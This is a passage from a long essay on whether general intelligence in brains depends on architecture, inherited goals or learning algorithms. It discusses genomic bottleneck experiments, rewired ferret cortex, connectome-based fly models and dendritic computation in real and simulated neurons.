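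Doya's scheme is good evidence that architecture can make up for a simple learning rule. Engineers already knew all three types of learning in it, but the cerebellum adds a fibre that delivers the right error to the right cell.

### One cortical circuit or many?

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit, and that its areas do different things mainly because they have different inputs and outputs. If he was right, evolution only had to find one good circuit and copy it, and an engineer might be able to do the same.

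Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this idea with the rewired ferrets that Cannell cites. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the researchers tested whether the ferrets saw these signals or heard them. They rewired only one side of each brain, then taught the ferrets to go left when a light reached the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light that reached only the rewired side. A ferret that heard the light should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell stripes of different widths apart, although the normal pathway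 can make out finer stripes.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) examined the rewired tissue. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons respond best to similar angles, forming a map with "pinwheels", points around which all the angles meet. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but their map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the normal visual cortex.

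The connections within the area also ended up somewhere between those of normal visual and auditory cortex. A tracer injected at one point marked about 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired cortex and normal visual cortex, compared with about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The rewired patches were larger and less regularly spaced than the visual ones. In *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found that rewiring changed the connections between the two halves of the brain but not those from the thalamus to the cortex.

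So visual input can turn auditory cortex into a passable visual cortex, which supports Mountcastle. The remaining differences could come from inherited features of auditory cortex or from the unusual route the signals took. Other researchers had concluded from experiments that angle maps develop from an inherited scaffold that experience hardly affects. Sharma and colleagues object that those experiments mostly deprived animals of vision, often after the map had begun to form, and so couldn't show what a different pattern of input would do.

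Replacing one sense with another is also a modest test of a circuit that is supposed to learn language and planning too. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, that wouldn't establish whether its common circuit uses a learning algorithm that engineers know. The ferret experiments do show that much depends on the connections between regions, because changing those connections was enough to give a region a new function.

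### Zador's case against learning

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argues that animals don't learn most of their behaviour during their lives. He begins with a system that answers questions about pictures, trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many answers, a child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year.

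Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a powerful way of learning without labels. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake that is mostly unsupervised learning, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Zador replies that many animals have skills too soon after birth to have learned them this way, since even a clever algorithm needs experience to learn from. Squirrels leap between trees at a few months old, colts walk within a few hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start.

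Deer mice provide a more controlled example. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador uses two imaginary species, equally capable as adults, to explain why evolution would favour such instincts. One is born with 98% of its adult ability. The other is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of its young die during that month, so the first species will outcompete it. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end, as it does when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

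Most abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Neurons in a rat's hippocampus called place cells each become active when the rat is in a particular spot. A map made of these cells appears the first time a young rat explores open ground outside the nest, so the ability to form one is innate, but the rat has to learn each new map. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, though they have to learn whose face is whose.

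The argument is strong for spiders but weaker for general intelligence. Zador grants that people are outliers who spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. An instinct for digging doesn't explain how someone learns algebra, and no ancestor could have passed on an instinct for algebra. He answers that inherited wiring gives learning a head start, and that human brains use no principle that a mouse's brain lacks. The hard part would then be matching the intelligence of a mouse. Wack (2026) also sees architecture as the hard part, but his perspective article *Beyond scaling* proposes that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have four different architectures for passing feedback through the brain, so several redesigns would remain after matching a mouse.

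### What fits in a genome

If wiring is so important, the genome has to contain it somehow. Zador compares how much the genome can hold with how much a complete list of the brain's connections would need:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.
2. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 100 trillion synapses.
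3. To list a synapse, the genome would have to identify the neuron it leads to. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
4. The whole list would therefore need 37 × 10¹⁴ bits, or nearly 4 quadrillion.

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, which Zador rounds up to "at least six orders of magnitude". The estimate understates the gap, because it leaves out the strengths of the synapses and assumes that all DNA is used to encode wiring.

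A genome can specify every connection in a small enough brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302 × 302 entries and takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so Zador concludes that it must contain rules for growing the wiring. He calls this size limit the genomic bottleneck. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) also concludes that brain development follows orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

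A genome this small doesn't necessarily leave nearly everything to learning, because a short rule can specify a very large network. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. An instinct could also take little information to encode if its circuit is regular enough. But Zador's own examples of short rules include "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which leaves everything to learning or some other search. A 750-megabyte genome could hold either kind of rule, or many of both. The details it doesn't list can come from repeating a pattern, from chance as the brain grows, or from experience, and we can't tell from the genome's size how much comes from each.

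The genomic bottleneck affects comparisons between children and machines. Zador points out that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and learning, so "supervised evolution" might be as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". A child benefits from the experience of countless ancestors, which makes its ability to learn from few examples less surprising. But the child inherits that experience only in a form condensed enough to fit in the genome.

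### A network with a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador's laboratory tested whether short rules can encode a skill. The study used two networks. One acts as the brain and does the task. The other, which is much smaller, acts as the genome and generates the brain network's weights. Each neuron in the brain network has a label made of ones and zeros, much as real neurons carry molecular tags. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them.

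The researchers trained the brain network for a few steps, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could. They used its imperfect copy as the brain network's new starting weights and repeated the cycle. In the end, they measured how well a brain network performed with the generated weights before any training of its own:

| Task | Times smaller than the full set of weights | Correct with random weights | Correct with generated weights, untrained | Correct after full training |
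|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 | 10% | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361 | 10% | 56% | 89% |

For the digits, about 2,000 numbers worked nearly as well as 600,000. The method also worked for video games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network played almost as well before training as after, even when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than its full set of weights.

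The results for learning were less impressive. On the photographs, networks with generated weights started at a higher level but then improved at the same rate as networks that had reached that level by training. This counts somewhat against Zador's suggestion that inherited wiring helps animals learn quickly, since the generated weights gave the networks only a head start. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved a network from digits to pictures of clothing, it learned more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

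Compression gave better results on a harder task, in which the researchers took networks that could classify photographs and retrained them to read house numbers. Generating the starting weights from a "genome" 92 times smaller than the weights helped as much as copying every weight. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, networks with generated weights reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for networks with copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. So compression seems to keep features that are useful for vision in general, but only in layers that contain such features.

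Compressing a network's weights into a smaller genome may improve what the network learns. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary networks often found odd ways to move fast, such as tumbling on their heads or gliding on their backs. Networks with a genome 4.9 times smaller than their weights ran normally, and these networks also adapted sooner than the ordinary ones when the researchers increased gravity by half.

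These experiments show that a small set of rules can encode a skill, as Zador's theory requires. They are weaker evidence about how evolution would find the rules. In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, what the brain network learns in one generation directly shapes the next generation's genome. Animals can't pass on what they learn in this way, and Shuvaev and colleagues call this part biologically unrealistic. They think natural selection would have a similar effect over time, because animals born closer to a useful skill survive more often. The brain would also need more than 100 times as much compression as the method achieved even in the games.

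### A model fly with real wiring

Another way to find out how much wiring matters is to copy it from an animal. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. They used a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, that other researchers had made with electron microscopes.

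The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers used measurements to set which neurons connect, how many synapses join them, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. They didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is, or how strong a single synapse is between any two types. They assumed that all neurons of a type are alike and that the same circuit repeats across the eye, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the wiring diagram, they would have had well over a million.

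They then trained those 734 numbers by gradient descent, using backpropagation, until the model could estimate how things were moving in short video clips. They used no recordings from flies in the training. They made 50 versions with different starting values, focused on the ten that did the task best, and compared these with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies.

Experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the model that did best at the task was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the fly's two best-known types of motion detector, T4 for brightening edges and T5 for darkening ones, and predicted that the cells that send them input don't respond to the direction of motion.

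Lappalainen and colleagues then removed the task training and the detailed wiring one at a time, and found that both were necessary. Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still got the brightness preferences right but did badly on direction. Models trained on the task but given only which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted the recordings poorly.

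This is a clear success for architecture, since the measured wiring left so little for training to find. But backpropagation here is a substitute for whatever evolution and development did, because a fly doesn't tune its neurons by watching film clips. The fly's visual system is also unusually regular, with the same small circuit under each facet of the eye. Experience can change much more of the detail in a mammal's cortex.

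Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, studied the connections of six other cell types in the same part of the fly's brain. Without training a model, he predicted that these cells help the fly see shapes by responding to the angle of edges. His method still relies on knowing what tasks a visual system might perform, because the diagram alone doesn't identify them.

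### Steering a learner

Marblestone thinks the more important inheritance is a set of objectives. He told Patel that evolution may have built many loss functions for different brain areas and stages of development, which together would form a curriculum. He was more cautious than the interview's headline, calling the idea a "personal hunch" and allowing that evolution may also have changed the architecture.

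Survival and reproduction are useless as rewards for learning, because an animal that waited for them would die before it learned anything. Animals therefore need rewards for things that lead to survival, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone suggests that beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and that young squirrels may pay special attention to acorns. Such differences could lead two animals with much the same cortex to acquire very different skills.

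Byrnes proposes that the brain has a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the learning subsystem produces little of use at birth. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed, controls innate reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

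The difficulty is that people care about things evolution couldn't have foreseen. Someone can feel ashamed at the thought of a famous scientist hearing them make a mistake, but no gene can specify which neurons in that person's cortex will come to represent a famous scientist. Marblestone explains Byrnes's solution to Patel with the example of a spider:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person's skin. The superior colliculus, a simple visual system in the brainstem, detects it, and the steering subsystem makes the person flinch.
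2. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was doing just before it. The flinch itself supplies the right answer, so this is ordinary supervised learning.
3. Neurons in the cortex that represent spiders turn out to be good predictors, so their connections to this group strengthen. Irrelevant neurons lose their influence.
4. Later, somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The innate detector has seen nothing, but the words activate the cortex's spider neurons, and the predictor sets off the same alarm.

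Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands, each for a different innate reaction, such as laughing, crying or getting goosebumps. The cortex does the generalising, so the steering subsystem doesn't need to represent the meaning of the word "spider". This part of the theory needs no new learning algorithm. Byrnes expects the undiscovered algorithm to be in the cortex, which has to build the concepts.

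Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, since we would expect it if evolution put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex fairly generic. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might need many specialised cells whether or not they train the cortex.

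Evidence about particular drives is more direct. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse meets others again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has found hypothalamic neurons that control when mice mate. Researchers can therefore identify circuits for inherited social drives, though these studies don't show how such a drive becomes attached to a learned concept.

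Songbirds come closer to showing that. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note moves closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird must have inherited the urge to copy, but it learned the song it compares its own with. So a brain can calculate rewards from something it has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre, so even a small brain can have many teaching signals.

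A computer model from 2012 shows that simple innate signals can be enough for learning complicated concepts. Shimon Ullman and two colleagues gave it a built-in detector for one object moving another. The model labelled whatever caused the movement as a probable hand and learned from those labels to recognise hands in general. It then learned to tell where a person was looking by assuming that people look at what their hands are doing. In *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence* (2019), Ullman calls such starting points "proto concepts" and argues that complex concepts are neither innate nor learned on their own. The model shows that this method works on video, but infants may learn differently.

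The main objection is that the theory is hard to test. Marblestone, its best-known supporter, told Patel that it is "very speculative" and that he finds it hard to say what the next experiment should be. In Asterisk, he writes that testing it without a better map of the brain would be something of a fishing expedition. A theory with up to thousands of assessors, most of them still unidentified, can also fit almost any result. Researchers could silence the neurons behind a flinch and check whether the amygdala then fails to learn what predicts the flinch. But other theories of how animals learn fear predict the same failure, so a positive result would add little support for this one.

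### Can wiring and goals be told apart?

In a machine, a designer can change the objective without changing the architecture because the two are separate pieces of code. In a brain, an inherited goal is itself a circuit whose output changes synapses elsewhere, and the genome builds it with the same kind of wiring rules that it uses for everything else. Ullman makes the same point about his proto concepts, which he thinks could consist of cortical regions whose initial connections supply error signals to particular targets. One circuit can also both produce behavior and train other circuits. On Byrnes's theory, the neurons that produce a flinch also train the amygdala.

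The distinction between inherited wiring and inherited goals still makes sense if it refers to what a circuit does. A circuit acts as a goal when it changes other connections, and as plain wiring when it only produces behaviour. This makes some cases easy to classify. A colt that walks within hours of birth has had little time to learn from any reward, so most of its skill must already be in its wiring. A songbird that needs thousands of attempts to learn its song has inherited something closer to a goal.

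Zador's deer mice are harder to classify. They may inherit a program for digging a burrow of a certain shape, or they may dig until the burrow feels right. The experiment with foster mothers rules out imitation but can't distinguish between the two. Researchers could watch a young mouse's first attempts and test whether it still improves when they block the signals that could be rewarding it. If its first burrow already has the right shape, the mouse has inherited more than a goal.

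The fly model suggests a more general method of holding the wiring fixed while changing the task, or the reverse, and seeing which version best predicts recordings from the animal. Lappalainen and colleagues could do this because they had the wiring diagram and a good idea of what the circuit was for, but nobody has either for the human cortex. Marblestone told Patel that these questions are "all commingled" as long as researchers don't know how the brain's areas connect or what learning rule those areas use.

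## Are artificial neurons fair models of real neurons?

In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick argued that most artificial neural networks were unrealistic in important respects. In the brain, backpropagation seemed to need signals that travel rapidly backwards along a neuron's output fibre. The networks also used units that excite some of their targets and inhibit others, which neurons in the cortex rarely do. Theorists have since answered much of his objection to backpropagation, but the standard unit has changed little. If that unit leaves out something intelligence depends on, known algorithms in a better architecture might still not produce general intelligence.

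### A weighted sum beside a living cell

The unit goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. Today's version passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a simple curve. One common curve gives 0 for a negative total and leaves a positive total as it is. A pyramidal cell in the cortex differs from this in at least six ways:

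| Feature | Artificial neuron | Pyramidal cell | Possible substitute in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One number | Spikes, whose timing may matter | Units that emit pulses in small time steps |
| Combining inputs | One sum | Inputs on a branch interact before they reach the cell body | A separate unit for each branch |
| Excitation and inhibition | One unit can do both | The cell excites its targets, and other cells do the inhibiting | Units with a fixed sign |
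| Neuromodulators | Usually none | Chemicals such as dopamine change how the cell responds and learns | An extra input that rescales many units |
| Changes inside the cell | Usually none | Gene activity and ion channels alter how easily the cell fires | A slowly changing memory in each unit |
| Glia (brain cells other than neurons) | None | They clear away transmitters and affect nearby synapses | Slow units that act on many connections |

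Each row simplifies a lot of biology. Norepinephrine, for example, comes largely from the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem region. According to SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron*, neurons in different parts of this region have different connections and activity, though scientists long thought the region broadcast a single signal. Neurons near the top connect mainly to the cortex and forebrain, and became active when mice changed their choice after a bad outcome. Neurons near the bottom connect to the brainstem and spinal cord, and fired faster just before mice ignored a cue that might have led to a reward.

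Real neurons may not combine their inputs in just one way. Ang, Clopath and Kozlov (2026) recorded from the auditory cortex of mice while the mice heard pairs of syllables from mouse calls, and reported the results in *Flexible integration of natural stimuli by auditory cortical neurons*. Many responses to a pair were about as strong as the response to the more effective syllable alone. When the two syllables had very different frequencies, the responses were more like a test for whether both were present. A single neuron could respond in either way, depending on the pair, whereas an artificial unit normally applies the same activation function to every input.

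### One or the other, but not both

Some functions are beyond a single artificial neuron, whatever its weights. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when one of two inputs is on but false when both are:

| First input | Second input | Desired output | Sum if both weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a unit turns on when the weighted total of its two inputs exceeds a threshold. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold can't be negative. Each input has to turn it on alone, so each weight must be larger than the threshold. The sum of the two weights is then larger still, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are present, when it should stay off. The same problem arises with any activation curve that never falls as the total rises.

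Three units can detect when exactly one of two inputs is present. The first turns on if the sum of the inputs is above 0.5, meaning that at least one is present. The second turns on if the sum is above 1.5, meaning that both are. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and turns on if the result is above 0.5.

Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from living human tissue outside the body and found a calcium-based pulse in dendrites that could do the same job within one cell. Unlike an all-or-nothing spike, this pulse was largest when the input only just reached the threshold, and it shrank as the input grew stronger.

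*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) uses a formula for the pulse that follows Gidon et al.'s model. The current behind the pulse is at full strength when the dendrite is at the threshold of −36 millivolts. It falls to about 43% at 10 millivolts above the threshold and about 18% at 20 millivolts above. One input therefore produces a large pulse, while two together push the voltage so high that the pulse nearly disappears.

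Gidon et al. measured the pulse in real cells but demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on those measurements. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the model's upper dendrite computes XOR, its cell body fires if it receives one or more inputs, and its other branches respond only to inputs that arrive together. The single modeled cell therefore works like a small network.

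Brains are noisier than this two-input test, so Li and colleagues simulated synapses that each fired at random, about 20 times a second. Either group of synapses alone made the dendrite spike, but both together held it at a steady high voltage, which stopped the spikes. The effect appeared in models of three differently shaped human cells, and spreading the synapses over several branches instead of one made little difference. The effect disappeared when all the synapses fired at the same instant. Whether a living cell computes XOR may therefore depend on the timing of its inputs, which nobody has measured during human thought.

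It is also unclear whether the pulse has anything to do with human intelligence. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in a report carried by ECN that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species. Human dendrites could be unusually complex, or rodent dendrites unusually simple.

Engineers can compute XOR with three units, or with one unit whose output rises and then falls as its total input grows. If the total is s, the output s × (2 − s) is 0, 1 and 0 for totals of 0, 1 and 2, which is XOR. Many LLMs contain units that multiply two weighted sums, and s × (2 − s) is such a product.

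### How large a network does it take to imitate one cell?

XOR is only one function, and a pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) took a more general approach. They simulated a neuron, recorded its inputs and outputs, and looked for the smallest artificial network that could predict the outputs from the inputs with millisecond precision.

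They began with a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires when the total, which fades over time, reaches a threshold. A network with only one hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the last 80 milliseconds of activity at its 100 synapses.

They then modelled a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. None of the fully connected networks they tried fit it well, but a convolutional network running along the time axis did, with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Given two moments, one with a spike and one without, it would have identified the one with the spike about 99% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed.

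Most of this complexity came from one type of receptor. An NMDA receptor passes much current only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of nearby synapses. Its current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at slightly different times can combine. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

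The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on how exact the imitation has to be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that Beniaguev and colleagues' results were almost as good with four layers as with more. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel needed only two, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, but studies of that period tried to predict a cell's average firing rate rather than each spike. If brains ignore much of the exact timing of spikes, the larger networks reproduce detail that brains don't use.

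A system can also be hard to imitate without computing anything useful. Predicting how a leaf will tumble in the wind takes a lot of calculation, but the leaf isn't solving a problem. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) addresses this objection by testing a simulated rat neuron on real tasks. With suitable synapses, the neuron classified images and sounds much better than a simple artificial neuron. It also solved ten-bit parity, a ten-input version of XOR that requires reporting whether an odd number of inputs are on. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA mechanisms or collapsed the branches into a simpler shape.

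In a July 2026 study, members of the same group found that human cortical neurons are harder for an artificial network to imitate than those of other mammals, according to an AlphaGalileo press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*. This complicates the argument that a human brain is a primate brain with more neurons, because the neurons themselves may differ. The most important comparison here is with chimpanzees, because if their neurons are as complex as ours, neuron complexity can't explain why only people do algebra.

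### A rule in the dendrites, a sound in the cell body

All the computations described so far took place in simulated cells. On 15 October 2026, a team led by Xu Ninglong at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published evidence from living mice in *Science*, according to Noticias Latam's *¿Las neuronas pueden funcionar como minicomputadoras?* (2026). *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, a preprint that appears to be an earlier version, describes the same kind of task and the same main finding.

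The mice heard a tone and licked one of two ports, depending on whether the tone was low or high. From time to time the researchers changed the rule for sorting the tones, and the mice had to adapt to keep getting water. A microscope recorded the apical dendrites and cell bodies of layer 5 neurons in the auditory cortex. Activity in the cell body mainly reflected the sound, while activity in the dendrite mainly reflected the rule that the mouse had inferred. When the researchers used light to suppress the dendrites, the cell bodies no longer gave the output needed for flexible sorting, and the mice got worse at rule-based decisions.

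How much the cell has to compute depends on how the rule changes. Suppose the tones have pitches from 1 to 7, and the boundary between low and high is 3.5 under rule A and 4.5 under rule B. A simple unit can handle this by adding 1 to the pitch when rule A applies and outputting "high" if the total is above 4.5. A tone of 4 then counts as high under rule A and low under rule B. But if the new rule swaps the two ports, so that low tones belong on the right, the task becomes a form of XOR, which a simple unit can't compute.

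The recordings show that information about the rule is present in the dendrite, but not that the dendrite worked out the rule, which could reach it in feedback from other brain areas. Chinese state television claimed more in a report reprinted in 科学网's *神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能* (2026). It described a neuron that proposes a hypothesis and immediately checks it against the senses, and said this is why people learn from far fewer examples than AI systems. Suppressing a signal in trained mice shows that they needed the signal for this task, but not how many examples they would have needed with a different kind of neuron.

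Like brains, machines can already keep a changeable rule separate from their lasting knowledge. An LLM will sort the same list differently if the prompt contains a different rule, without any change to its weights. The mice had a harder task, because they had to discover the rule from rewards.

### Can a cell hold a memory?

In the usual account, the brain learns by changing the strengths of its synapses and stores memories in those strengths. Some researchers think neurons also store memories in other ways. If they do, an artificial network that stores what it learns only in its weights might leave out part of how the brain stores memories.

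A team at UT Southwestern found memory-like behaviour in dendrites. In the experiment, described in Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan* (2026), mice explored a virtual world for drops of water while the researchers recorded place cells in the hippocampus. In familiar surroundings, the dendrites and the cell body were active together. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adapted at once, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern. A neuron could therefore respond to a change while keeping a trace of what it had learned before. The Transmitter's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* calls the findings the first evidence from living animals that dendrites and cell bodies have separate roles in computation. But the old pattern might also come from other neurons that hadn't yet adapted and were still sending the same signals,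 in which case the memory would be in the network rather than in the dendrites.

Better evidence for storage inside a cell comes from the cerebellum. A Purkinje cell can learn to pause its firing at a particular moment after a signal, which helps an animal blink just before a puff of air. Theorists had assumed that other neurons supplied inputs at different times and that the cell learned which ones to weaken. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University bypassed those neurons in ferrets by stimulating the cell's input fibres directly. The input contained no information about when to pause, yet the cells learned the right delay. They still paused at the right time when the researchers blocked the neighbouring inhibitory neurons. The cells had apparently stored an interval of a few hundred milliseconds internally.

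A bolder claim is that molecules can carry a memory from one animal to another. In 2018, David Glanzman's laboratory at UCLA gave sea slugs mild electric shocks, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. When the researchers injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, those also withdrew for longer. But this kind of learning is a general increase in a reflex, and the RNA may have produced it just by making certain neurons more excitable. The experiment gives no reason to think that RNA could transfer the memory of a place or an event.

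Only the Purkinje result clearly adds something to the standard unit, an adjustable delay. A programmer can add such a delay to an artificial unit, and gradient descent can tune it. We still don't know how the Purkinje cell sets its own delay, so we know less about the learning rule than about the storage.

### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

If so much happens inside cells and between them, a complete map of a brain's connections should be a poor guide to what the brain does. Researchers can test this with the roundworm *C. elegans*. A nearly complete map of the connections among its 302 neurons came out in 1986, and forty years later researchers still can't work out the worm's behaviour from the map alone.

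The diagram comes from electron microscope images, which show where neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, how each cell responds to its inputs, or how either changes when the worm is hungry. In 2023, Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton measured how neurons affect one another in 23,433 pairs by activating neurons with light, usually one at a time, and recording how the rest responded. The responses often differed from what the diagram predicted. Using mutant worms, the team traced part of the difference to chemicals that spread from one neuron to another without a synapse between them.

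Most of the worm's neurons pass on graded voltages instead of spikes, which makes them closer to artificial neurons than ours are in that respect. So the wiring diagram's failure comes mainly from missing parameters and missing connections, not from spikes. Training could supply the missing parameters in the fly model, but chemical signals outside the synapses probably matter less in a fast visual circuit than when a worm decides whether to look for food.

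None of this suggests an unknown learning algorithm. Chemical signals between neurons are a second set of connections, and a full account of the worm's architecture would have to include them. People who think architecture is the hard part can accept the worm as evidence that the wiring diagrams leave out some of the architecture.

### Does a complex neuron require a new principle?

The complexity of real neurons probably doesn't mean that AI needs a new principle, because several simple artificial units can substitute for one complex neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues built such a substitute for their simulated cell. More generally, mathematicians proved around 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, if it has enough units. Complex neurons may make a computation more efficient, but simple units can also do it.

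Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex needed its own copy, the total would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ parameters, hundreds of thousands of times more than in an LLM with a few hundred billion. This is probably a great overestimate, because cells of the same type could share most of their parameters and a machine may not need to reproduce every spike. But even the full number would be a problem of hardware and energy, which engineers could work on without a new theory of learning.

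A better defence of the complex neuron is that a network that matches its outputs may still learn differently. When a neuron learns, it changes some of its few thousand synapses. To make the matching change, a network of 9.2 million weights might have to adjust a great many of them together, and an ordinary learning rule is not guaranteed to find that adjustment from the same experience.

An engineer can get around part of this difficulty by freezing the imitation and placing one adjustable weight in front of each of its inputs, to act as a synapse. *What can a neuron compute* uses a related method, called TwinProp, which passes gradients through an artificial "twin" of the cell to find good strengths and positions for the synapses. The simulated cell that solved ten-bit parity learned this way, so backpropagation, a familiar algorithm, can train a complex neuron.

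A real cell has no artificial copy of itself to learn from, but simpler learning rules also work in simulations. *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (Bicknell and Häusser, 2021) derives one from the physics of how current flows through dendrites. With it, single simulated neurons learned computations that normally take a network. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* (Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that depends on calcium near the synapse and on dopamine. With it, a model of a neuron from the striatum solved the feature binding problem, in which a cell has to respond to certain combinations of features but not to others made from the same parts. For example, it might have to respond to a red strawberry and a yellow banana, but not to a yellow strawberry or a red banana.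 Both rules are new in their details, but reward signals and local activity were already familiar parts of learning rules.

These simulations trained one cell at a time on small problems. Nobody has shown that a large network of simple units can match what a large network of dendritic neurons would learn from the same experience, and experiments on mice give some reason to doubt it. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* reports that when researchers activated neurons that inhibit the outermost apical branches, mice had trouble relearning after a change of rule but could still do what they had learned before. If the branches only added computing power, the old behaviour would probably have suffered too.

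Wright and colleagues found that different branches of one neuron follow separate learning rules. SyNergy (2026), a Munich research cluster, describes a model in which control over learning at individual dendrites could let a circuit learn new things while keeping its old memories. A standard network has nothing equivalent, since any of its weights can change with every new example.

But if dendrites matter to learning because they carry error signals to individual neurons, as the MIT experiment suggests, machines may not need them, since backpropagation already does that job. To make the case for a new principle, researchers would have to show that dendrites do something more, such as protecting old memories or choosing which synapses should learn from an event, and that a larger network of simple units, trained by known methods, can't learn to do the same.

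## When a trained network matches brain activity, does it work like a brain?

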